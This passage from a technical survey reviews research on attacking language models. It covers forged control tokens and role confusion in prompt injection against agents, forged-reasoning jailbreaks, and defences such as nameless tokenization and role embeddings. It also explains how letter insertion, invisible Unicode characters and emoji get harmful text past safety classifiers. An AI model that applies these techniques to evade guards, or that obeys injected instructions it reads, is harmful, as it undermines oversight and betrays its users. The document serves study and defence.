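Programming interfaces sometimes give customers more control than a chat window. At the time of the *ChatBug* study, customers could change GPT-3.5's template through Microsoft's Azure service. Google's and Anthropic's interfaces did not allow this, but they let customers write the start of the assistant's reply. These options determine which of the attacks a customer can use.

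### Do newer hosted models have the same weakness?

A model stores information about a request the same way whether it runs on a user's computer or a company's server. A hosted copy of Llama 3 8B should therefore rely on the template as Leong and colleagues describe, and jailbreaks written as ordinary messages could still disturb the information stored at the template tokens. This is a conjecture for proprietary models, because outsiders can't patch their activations and the largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

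The evidence on behaviour is also old, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced all four commercial models that Jiang and colleagues tested. The results don't show how the newer models respond to altered templates. The experiments with Vicuna show that training can greatly reduce this weakness, but they don't show whether these companies have used such training.

Newer models often reason in text before they answer, which adds many tokens between the template and the answer. They could recognise a harmful request during this reasoning even if they missed it at the template. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains a model to make its safety decision before it starts to reason. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a safe model would refuse each request, and the reasoning model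 learns to represent that estimate in its activations.

This could make the early decision more accurate, but it might also make the model depend on it more. Leong and colleagues' experiment instead supports checking for harm throughout the answer. Patching a reasoning model's template activations before and after such training would show whether its refusals had come to depend more on them.

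## Can plain text forge the markers that say who is speaking?

An attacker who can't change the chat template can still write text that imitates its control tokens, for example on a web page that an AI agent will read. In control-token forgery, the tokenizer converts the typed marker into the real control token, with the same ID the template would have produced. In role confusion, the model receives only ordinary tokens but treats them as coming from someone else because of how they look or sound. Developers can prevent control-token forgery by changing how they encode messages. Role confusion affects commercial models released in 2026 and is harder to fix because it results from what the model learned in training.

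### How typed text becomes a control token

In the toy vocabulary, number 11 opens a user message. Because developers write templates as text, this token needs a written form, such as [USER]. Before the tokenizer applies its merge rules, it looks up such strings in a separate table and replaces each one with its number, wherever it occurs. If a web page contains "bug[USER]hugs", the tokenizer produces

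0, 7, 11, 9, 5

and nothing in this sequence shows that the 11 came from the web page instead of the template.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang and colleagues tested how common this is. From the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site, they kept the 256 that had a chat template, control tokens and a tokenizer they could load safely. They put the written forms of each model's control tokens into a user message. All 256 tokenizers turned typed text into a real control token, and 99.6 percent also did so when the message went through the function that serving software normally uses to apply the template.

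The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat control tokens in a message as ordinary text. With this setting on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers still allowed forgery. The setting affects only tokens that the model's developers have registered as "special", and 56.2 percent of the models have at least one unregistered control token. These unregistered tokens most commonly mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The setting failed on 85 percent of Qwen tokenizers and 72 percent of DeepSeek's, but on none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

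This gap is serious for agents because they receive web pages and emails as tool results. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found the gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of 400 popular chat models use. They confirmed that vLLM, a common program for running open models, passes markers typed in a tool result to the model as control tokens. Some hosted services reject messages that contain such strings, so these results apply mainly to open-weight models that organisations run themselves.

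### Nameless tokenization

Only the template needs to produce control tokens, so Yang and colleagues encode messages with a tokenizer that cannot produce them. They make it by copying the original tokenizer and emptying the table that links strings to control tokens, leaving the vocabulary and merge rules unchanged. To build a prompt, the software first fills the template with placeholders instead of messages. It then finds the control tokens that came from the template and inserts their numbers directly. The altered tokenizer encodes everything else, including the messages.

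In the example, the template can still insert token 11, but the string [USER] on the web page becomes several ordinary tokens for its brackets and letters. The control tokens still have numbers and embeddings, but no text maps to them, which is why the method is called nameless tokenization.

If *E*(*t*) is the set of token numbers that the altered copy produces for a text *t*, and *C* is the set of control tokens, the guarantee is

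*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*

This is guaranteed by the design because only the emptied table could turn text into a control token, so developers don't need to anticipate misspellings or other tricks. Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 variations on the written markers, using changes such as different capitalization and invisible characters. By default, 27.3 percent of them produced a control token. The usual setting reduced this to 5.1 percent, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero.

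The guarantee depends on where a tokenizer keeps its control tokens. Zhan and colleagues point out that Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, has five of them in its base vocabulary, so removing the table may not be enough. They solve this by searching for a way to split the text that avoids the forbidden token numbers. Such a split always exists in a byte-level tokenizer, which can fall back on single bytes.

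Filters offer a simpler defence. They delete the written markers, replace them with a placeholder or swap their characters for similar-looking ones. The filters in Yang and colleagues' test blocked all the variations too, but a filter changes the message. That is a problem for a programmer who asks about a log file containing such markers. To measure the damage, the researchers wrote 200 questions that required a model to copy, identify, count or redact markers in a block of text. The table gives the average accuracy of five open models:

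| Treatment of typed markers | Ordinary tasks | Copying | Redacting | All questions about markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Placeholder | 89.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Similar characters | 88.6% | 0.0% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 88.9% | 74.0% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Nameless tokenization barely reduces performance on ordinary tasks, where it produced exactly the same tokens as the standard method. It also greatly improved answers to questions about markers, although two of the filters did slightly better on redaction. Even without a filter, models did badly on these questions, partly because a model copying a marker can produce the control token that ends its reply. The questions were artificial, so they don't show how often this kind of text occurs in practice.

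### How much does the real control token add?

A forged marker can influence a model through its appearance as well as its token ID. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues gave the five models texts to classify or answer questions about, with an added instruction to print a code instead. The system message described only the task. The injection succeeded 62.4 percent of the time with no marker, 92.8 percent with markers encoded as ordinary text, and 99.9 percent with real control tokens. A marker's appearance therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and its real token ID added only 7.1 more. Misspelled markers worked 93.0 percent of the time, so the exact string hardly mattered.

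The average gain of 7.1 points from real control tokens was limited partly because four of the models already followed the injected instruction at least 98 percent of the time when the markers were ordinary text. Most of that average comes from Ministral 3 8B, where real tokens added 32.8 points. The result also depends on the wording of the injected instruction. With a second version, the markers' appearance added 7.0 points, and real control tokens lowered the success rate by 1.2 points.

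The researchers then added a warning to the system message that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The table shows how often the injection still succeeded:

| Model | No marker | Marker as ordinary text | Real control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
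| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The warning protected Llama and Ministral from the plain injection but not from one with real control tokens. The identifier accounts for about three quarters of the forged turn's success in Ministral and about half in Llama. The warning had no effect on gpt-oss-20b, so blocking the control tokens couldn't help there.

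Zhan and colleagues found that the identifier had a much larger effect when the attack arrived in a tool result. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an injected instruction can make an agent call a tool chosen by the attacker. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system message containing the instruction, and then opened a new user message. They compared real control tokens with the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens.

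Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, which could affect the model by itself. As a control, the researchers kept the real control tokens and split some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result to add the same number of tokens. This changed the success rate by less than 2 points. The table gives the results for attacks that try to trigger a harmful tool directly:

| Model | Real control tokens, same length | Marker as ordinary text | Labels in plain words |
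|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

In the first three models, the real tokens added about 60 points. In Llama and Seed-OSS, markers encoded as ordinary text worked less well than plain labels such as "System:", so their appearance gave the attacker no advantage. In Qwen3 8B, however, appearance added 55 points and the identifier added 8.

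An earlier study found almost no effect of the identifier on Qwen3 8B. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the study's measure, the probability of the attacker's tool call, which stayed above 99 percent in every case.

The two studies' results differ most for Llama 3.1 8B, where the real identifier added 0.3 points in one and 58 in the other. The position of the attack probably explains much of this difference. Yang and colleagues put their instruction in the user's message, which a model normally obeys, and asked only for a harmless code. An instruction in a tool result has no authority unless the model treats it as part of a new message. The warning in the system message similarly took authority away from the user's message, and the identifier then mattered far more for Llama.

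Yang and colleagues also forged tool results inside the user's message for the two models whose templates had a tool role. Nameless tokenization reduced the attack's average success rate from 33.1 to 7.4 percent, mostly because of a large drop for Qwen3.8 27B.

Reasoning can partly make up for the lack of real control tokens in an attack. When Zhan and colleagues turned off Qwen3 8B's reasoning, the success rate of the attack with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, while the attack with real control tokens became slightly more successful. While reasoning, the model apparently interprets the forged text as a message and then follows it.

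### The authority of a single vector

A control token affects the model through its embedding, so Zhan and colleagues kept all the tokens in place and replaced only the embeddings at the forged markers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 98.2 percent of the time with the original embeddings, 98.4 percent with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token, and 96.1 percent with that of a different control token, but only 58.4 percent with the average of the embeddings for the marker's ordinary fragments.

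This intervention shows that a single vector at the marker's position can give an instruction its authority. The researchers did not trace which attention heads or MLPs respond to that vector, so they found the input to a possible circuit but not the circuit itself. They also compared three base models with their chat versions. Each chat version favoured real control tokens more strongly than its base model did, as one would expect if chat training teaches the model that these tokens mark real boundaries.

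The result for the nearest ordinary token also reveals a limit of defences in the tokenizer. An attacker can type an ordinary token, and the tokenizer has no reason to block it. Zhan and colleagues encoded all control tokens in the tool result as ordinary text and then searched through more than 100 alternative spellings for each model. The table shows how well the best alternatives worked:

| Model | No defence | Defence, simple respellings | Defence, searched spellings |
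|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

In every model except Qwen3 8B, the best spelling used ordinary tokens with embeddings close to those of the control tokens. MetaBreak had used the same kind of substitute to get past filters. So even when text can't produce a control token, it may still have the same effect as one.

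### When the defence makes an attack stronger

In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, nameless tokenization helped the attacker. The injected text closed the user's message, added a forged system message containing the instruction, and then opened another user message. On average, this worked 46.9 percent of the time with real control tokens and 68.0 percent after nameless tokenization. The rate rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.8 to 51.7 percent in Gemma 4 31B, but fell from 100 to 71.3 percent in Qwen3.8 27B. Deleting the markers also raised the average, to 64.5 percent, so the problem is not unique to nameless tokenization.

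Both defences leave the injected instruction inside the user's message. With real control tokens, the instruction is in a separate system message, followed by a new, empty user message. Without them, it is near the end of the message the model is about to answer and has the user's authority. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

The InjecAgent results fit the same explanation. The attack there also forged a system message. Removing the control tokens left the instruction in a tool result, which has little authority, and the success rate fell in all four models. Developers who adopt nameless tokenization should therefore keep untrusted documents out of the user's message.

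### Measuring which role a model perceives

Blocking forged control tokens does not address role confusion. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied this problem in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They developed role probes, which use a model's activations to estimate the role it assigns to each token.

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside the tags (the control tokens and text that mark a role) for each of the five roles in turn. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations of the words between them. Training on real conversations would give misleading results, because user messages often contain questions and reasoning has its own style, so the probe could learn to recognise style rather than the effect of the tags.

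The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent without any tags and 85 percent when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. In the user-tagged version, the probes assigned only a 2 percent probability that the same words came from the user.

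The probes had learned only the effect of tags, yet they responded to style. Style and tags must therefore change the model's activations in similar directions, and in this test style had a much stronger effect. The researchers found the same pattern in four open models, using 200 conversations. When they put user messages inside tool tags, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from the user.

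Tokenization contributes slightly to this. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins right after a control token, so an opening "The" is the token without a leading space. That token strongly increased the probability of reasoning, while the version with a space did not. An attacker can choose between them by adding or removing one space.

Position matters too. When Ye and colleagues put a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens into a text, it received only about a 5 percent probability of being a system message. Untagged text near the beginning scored far higher. *The Illusion of Role Separation* had found that models fine-tuned to distinguish system messages from user messages often relied on similar shortcuts, namely the type of task and closeness to the start of the text.

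A role probe has to divide its probability among the roles it was trained on, so a high score doesn't prove that the model has a clear belief about who is speaking. Later studies, including *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), have tried using role probes to detect prompt injection, which requires the probes to work on attacks as well as in controlled comparisons.

### Forged reasoning

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests, with and without forged reasoning in the user's message. The forged text imitated a model's reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable. Without it, the models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80 percent of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17 and 52 percent.

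The quality of the argument made little difference. The average success rate was 60 percent when the forged reasoning gave an absurd justification, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, and 63 percent when it gave a more plausible one. A model that treated the text as a user's argument would probably reject the absurd version more often.

The researchers then had another model rewrite the forged reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average success fell from 61 to 10 percent. They also changed individual features of the style in gpt-oss-20b:

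| Change to the forged reasoning | Probability of reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences made normal | 42% | 26% |
| All style removed | 20% | 10% |

The same relationship appeared across individual attempts. Those in the group with the lowest probability of reasoning succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the group with the highest.

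In a further experiment, the researchers hid the same harmful command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and surrounded it with 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers simply stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 percent in the group where the probe assigned the command the lowest probability of being user text to 70 percent in the group where it assigned the highest. This probability still predicted success after the researchers accounted for which role the wrapper claimed.

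These experiments are good evidence that style and false labels cause injections to succeed. They are weaker evidence that this happens by changing the role the model assigns to the text, because rewriting a text may also affect whether the model recognises it as an attack. A direct test would leave the text unchanged, move its activations from the direction for reasoning towards the direction for user text, and check whether the model stopped following the injected instructions. Ye and colleagues did not run this test or identify the attention heads that infer the role, so no known circuit explains these attacks.

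### Can attackers impersonate users to commercial models?

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) combined imitation markers with text that sounded like a user, a technique they call role spoofing. The models received the markers as ordinary tokens, so the attacks did not depend on forging control tokens.

A model may refuse a harmful instruction even when it believes that the instruction came from the user. To account for this, the researchers measured how often each model carried out a task at the real user's request, and compared that with how often it carried out the same kind of task when the request was in a tool result. They used office tasks such as handling email from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection in agents:

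| Model | Injected ÷ real | Real user asks | Injected request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 22.0% |

A ratio near 100 percent means that the model obeyed the impostor about as often as it obeyed the user. Claude Opus 5's ratio is slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. On simpler tasks that the researchers designed, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on five of six models and 72.5 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

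The attacker had an unusual advantage in the AgentDojo test because the software inserted the injected text into the tool result unchanged. AgentDojo normally "escapes" tool results, rewriting characters such as line breaks so that they can't be mistaken for structure. With the default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6 percent, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. With tool results in JSON, another common format, the attack worked on both models, with ratios of 82.6 and 83.6 percent. Escaping can therefore help, but its effect depends on the format and the model. The companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

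These results make role confusion the more important of the two weaknesses, because an agent can still obey forged messages after a developer has eliminated control-token forgery. Nameless tokenization is still worth adopting because it takes little effort and removes the forged markers that work best on several open models. Its benefit may grow as models become better at resisting plain-text injections.

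### Content or structure?

Edelman and colleagues also tested which cues models use to decide who wrote something. They gave each model a conversation and asked whether a short passage had come from a tool. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so the passage's style suggested the wrong role but no false markers surrounded it. In another, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation markers, so only the structure was misleading.

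Most models made mistakes in both versions, but in different proportions. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but often failed when the structure was misleading. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to misleading content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't give a stable ranking of the models, but they may explain why an attack that combines both cues is so effective.

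The correct rule is simple. To find out who wrote a message, a model only needs to find the latest real control token that opens a message and read the role named after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each can do this. The head in the first layer records what comes immediately before each token. The head in the second layer then gives each position *j* the score

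κ*j* + β(*n*<sub>*j*</sub> + *s*<sub>*j*</sub> + η*f*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *n*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the token names the user or a tool as the speaker, *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if a real opening marker comes just before it, and *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if an imitation marker does. Each is otherwise 0. The term κ*j* gives more weight to recent tokens, β makes structure more important than recency, and η determines how much weight the head gives to imitation markers.

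Suppose κ is 1 and β is 200. An attacker has put an imitation user message inside a real tool message. The real role name is at position 20, and the imitation role name is at position 50. The real role scores 20 + 200 × 2 = 420. If η is 0, the imitation scores 50 + 200 = 250, and the head correctly selects the tool. If η is 1, the imitation scores 50 + 200 × 2 = 450, and the head selects the user.

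In conversations without imitation markers, *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is always 0, so η has no effect. Training on such conversations can't teach this transformer to distrust imitation markers, even if it makes the model perfectly accurate on normal text. The proof shows that a robust solution exists, but real models may learn a different one.

### A toy experiment on training

To see what training produces in practice, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations. The users' and tools' words came from different probability distributions, which gave each role a recognisable "style". In the first stage of training, 90 percent of the conversations had no markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens. The second stage used real control tokens, as chat training does. The third stage added conversations in which tool messages had the user style or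 user messages had the tool style, and trained the model to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the models were almost always right on normal conversations and resisted imitation markers, but misleading content caused errors. They attended mainly to the words in the nearby message. The third stage largely solved that problem, but the models now attended to role names after markers and did not distinguish real control tokens from imitations, so false structure caused errors. An attack that combined false structure with false content remained effective throughout.

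The experiment shows how resistance to one kind of cue can increase reliance on another. Its relevance to large models depends on how closely the three stages resemble their training, since developers may also train on imitation markers. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5 27B to identify who wrote a passage. The table gives their accuracy on forms of attack that were not in the training:

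| Attack | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Other imitation markers | 0.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on, but the protection barely carried over to the other kind. The original model was already wrong on every attack, so this test could not show an increase in reliance on structure, as the toy experiment did. The researchers did not test the obvious defence, a copy trained on both kinds. They expect such training could stop the attacks they studied, but warn that models might still fail on new ones.

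### Adding the role to every token

A chat template marks a role only at the boundaries of a message, so the model has to carry that information to every token in between. Several proposed architectures instead attach the role to each token directly. The software that builds the prompt records where each message came from, and an attacker who controls only text can't change that record.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for the role to each token's embedding. If **e**<sub>*x*</sub> is the normal embedding of token *x* and **r**<sub>*h*</sub> is the vector for role *h*, the model receives

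**e**<sub>*x*</sub> + **r**<sub>*h*</sub>

*ASIDE* (2025) leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged but applies a fixed rotation to those of data, so the word "delete" has a different vector in a document than in an instruction. A forged control token in a document would also have a rotated vector, even if the tokenizer gave it the real token's ID.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that secure separation needs a label of this kind, which users can't write and later layers can't alter. It argues against ordinary control tokens because an attacker can include them in a message. Nameless tokenization prevents this if the attacker controls only text. But it doesn't label the words between the markers, so the model can still infer the wrong role from their style.

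Yang and colleagues tested both architectures with forged markers, using three published models that differed only in how they separated instructions from data. The table gives attack success under standard tokenization, except in the first row:

| Test | Ordinary model | Role vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Injection with no marker | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
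| Misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user message | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged system message | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly every attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Adding role vectors lowered accuracy by only one point and made forged messages succeed far less often, but plain injections succeeded more often. Combining role vectors with nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0 to 2.0 percent but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6 to 63.2 percent, so the two defences don't always reinforce each other. All three models come from one base model, and the loss of accuracy may differ with other base models.

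Other designs change attention or position numbers. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) adds role vectors and reduces the attention that the user's and assistant's tokens give to untrusted text. This limits how far an injected instruction can spread through the model. But an agent must attend to a web page to use the facts in it, so strong suppression could make it less useful. *The Illusion of Role Separation* changes the position numbers at the boundary between roles, which helped models distinguish system messages from user messages while relying less on shortcuts.

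All of these designs depend on the application to label text correctly. If a user pastes an email into a chat window, the software normally labels the whole message as the user's, including any instructions the email's author hid in it.

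## How does altered or added text get past safety classifiers?

A safety classifier, or guard, can check the messages a model receives or the answers it writes. The guard is usually much smaller than the model and may have a different tokenizer, training data and prompt. An attacker can exploit these differences by writing text that the guard classifies as harmless but that the model or a human reader still understands as intended. Splitting harmful requests into different tokens gets more of them past Llama Guard, but the attacker must control the token IDs, while other attacks need only ordinary text.

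### One added letter

In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) describe a spam filter that caught the message "You have an important customer service announcement from PREMIER". When they changed "announcement" to "aannouncement", the filter let the message through. A recipient would probably take the extra letter for a typo.

The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems. Their program finds the words that most affect a classifier's verdict and puts one letter in front of each. They tested it on nine classifiers, with 1,000 samples for each. The last column of the table gives the share of detected samples that got through once altered:

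| Task | Model family | Tokenizer | Detected unaltered | Missed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | RoBERTa | BPE | 62.2% | 2.1% |
| Prompt injection | DistilBERT | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.9% |
| Prompt injection | DeBERTa | Unigram | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Spam | RoBERTa | BPE | 98.1% | 4.3% |
| Spam | BERT | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.9% |
| Spam | XLM-RoBERTa | Unigram | 99.8% | 0.0% |
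| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | BPE | 78.4% | 25.3% |
| Toxic comments | DistilBERT | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Toxic comments | DeBERTa | Unigram | 87.7% | 0.0% |

The company's account, *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), explains the difference with the misspelling "finstructions". All three kinds of tokenizer keep the correct spelling, "instructions", as one token. BPE splits the misspelling into "fin", "struct" and "ions", and WordPiece splits it into "fins", "truct" and "ions", so a classifier that has learned to treat the token "instructions" as a sign of prompt injection no longer receives that token.

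WordPiece takes the longest match first, so adding a letter to the start of a word can shift every later token boundary. With BPE, the added letter separates the word from its leading space, so the merge rules can't build the usual token.

Unigram instead compares the probabilities of complete splits. Suppose "f" has a probability of 0.002 and "instructions" 0.0001, while "fin", "struct" and "ions" have 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. Multiplying the probabilities in each split gives 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for the first and 1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> for the second, so the tokenizer separates the "f" and keeps the familiar word.

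The classifier still has to recognise that word without its leading space. In one published example, the Unigram tokenizer originally encodes an insult as a token that includes the space. After the change, it uses a different token for the same letters without the space. The classifier flagged both versions, so it had evidently learned that both tokens are offensive.

The nine classifiers also differ in architecture and training, so the table alone can't show that the tokenizer causes the difference. A second experiment gives better evidence because it changes only how the text is split. Schulz and colleagues used a Unigram tokenizer to split the text, then translated the pieces into the vulnerable classifier's vocabulary. For WordPiece classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from 78.9 to 29.7 percent for spam and from 76.1 to 22.9 percent for toxic comments. For BPE classifiers,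 the rates fell only from 4.3 to 4.1 percent and from 25.3 to 18.9 percent. Token boundaries therefore explain most of the WordPiece failures but few of the BPE failures on these two tasks.

There is less evidence that altered prompts still work on the protected model. The researchers gave two altered prompts to Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, which answered each much as it had answered the original. One prompt asked for a password, and the model refused both the original and the altered version. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their example did not produce undesirable output.

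Schulz and colleagues recommend classifiers with Unigram tokenizers, and say that a HiddenLayer product can identify which family a classifier belongs to. Unigram protects against this change but not against altered text in general. They mention an earlier attack on Unigram classifiers, although it often made the text hard for the protected model to interpret.

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the security company Mindgard, tested twelve kinds of character change on six guards. The changes included accents, look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, and text hidden in invisible characters. Meta's Prompt Guard, a DeBERTa-family model with a Unigram tokenizer, missed only 0.15 percent of 476 injection prompts when they were unaltered, but an average of 70.4 percent across the twelve changes.

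### Characters that people can't see

Unicode, the standard for storing text, gives each character a number, and some characters are invisible. The zero-width space marks possible word and line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't put visible spaces between words, as *Institutional Books* (2026) explains. A variation selector changes the appearance of the character before it, for example from a plain check mark to a coloured emoji, but has no visible effect on an ordinary letter. Unicode also contains "tag" characters that mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Almost no font displays them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

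Whether a character is invisible depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of them.

A tokenizer processes every stored character, including invisible ones such as variation selectors. Most variation selectors have no token of their own, so the tokenizer encodes each as several byte tokens. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1's tokenizer encodes 91 percent of the 256 selectors as three tokens each, and GPT-4's encodes 92 percent as four each. A sentence followed by 100 selectors looks unchanged but typically contains 300 to 400 extra tokens.

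An attacker can use invisible characters to break up a word, much as an added letter does, or to write a whole hidden message. In tests by Hackett and colleagues, messages hidden in variation selectors after an emoji got past every guard every time. Messages written in tag characters got past the guards in 90 percent of injection attempts and 82 percent of jailbreak attempts. But a hidden message helps an attacker only if the protected model can read it, which the researchers acknowledge they did not measure rigorously.

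In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer inside ordinary trivia questions and tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow it. With neither a tool for running code nor a hint about the hidden text, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1 percent of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11 percent. With the tool and a system prompt that explained how to decode the text, the rate reached 98 to 100 percent for the most susceptible models.

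An attacker who controls only a web page can't normally add such an explanation to the system prompt. Hidden text that a guard misses is therefore most dangerous when the model behind the guard can run code and has been told to look for a message. The models also differed in which hidden characters they could read. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the messages in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed every message in tag characters. Graves suspects that tokenizers or training data explain this, but tested neither. Both companies have since released newer models.

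Invisible characters can also weaken a model's own refusals without containing any message. Gao and colleagues added 800 to 1,200 variation selectors to each of 50 harmful questions. They then searched for sequences that made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word of agreement. The table gives the share of questions that received a fully harmful answer, according to GPT-4:

| Model | Unaltered | Random selectors | Searched selectors |
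|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Randomly chosen selectors add just as many characters but have much less effect, so most of the attack's success comes from the search. Like the search for harmful re-splits, this search requires the model's output probabilities.

### Emoji inside words

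Emoji are visible, but tokenizers treat most of them much like variation selectors. In *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 split more than 97 percent of 1,393 emoji into several tokens. These tokens have little in common with those of the corresponding words.

Wei, Liu and Erichson (2024), in *Emoji Attack*, put spaces or emoji inside words in 1,432 harmful answers and asked eight models to judge them. The table gives the share they classified as unsafe:

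| Judge | Unaltered | Words split by spaces | Words split by emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |

All four specialised guards missed more of the altered answers than of the originals. The general commercial models did not, and GPT-3.5 flagged more of them. The researchers also used a separate model to find the position in each word where an emoji would change the word's embedding most. Placing emojis there lowered average detection only from 67.2 to 65.2 percent, so the exact position matters little.

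Because a user can't edit a model's answer before a guard checks it, Wei and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to put emoji in its answers during existing jailbreaks. Across ten judges, average detection fell from 62.4 to 50.4 percent. This comparison isolates the effect of emoji less well than the one in the table because the model wrote new answers, which may have been more or less harmful than the originals.

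*SelfGrader* (2026) presents a guard that bases its verdict on a model's output probabilities instead of a generated judgement. Its detection did not get worse when the text contained emoji.

Other attacks replace sensitive words with emoji. When Cui and colleagues rewrote harmful requests this way, GPT-4o's answers to 65.8 percent of them received the highest harmfulness grade. That fell to 14.0 percent when they translated the emoji back into words. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell only from 65.2 to 55.2 percent, so most of the effect on that model came from the new wording. Results also depend on the prompts. *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 50 emoji prompts on four small open models and succeeded with 0 to 10 percent of them.

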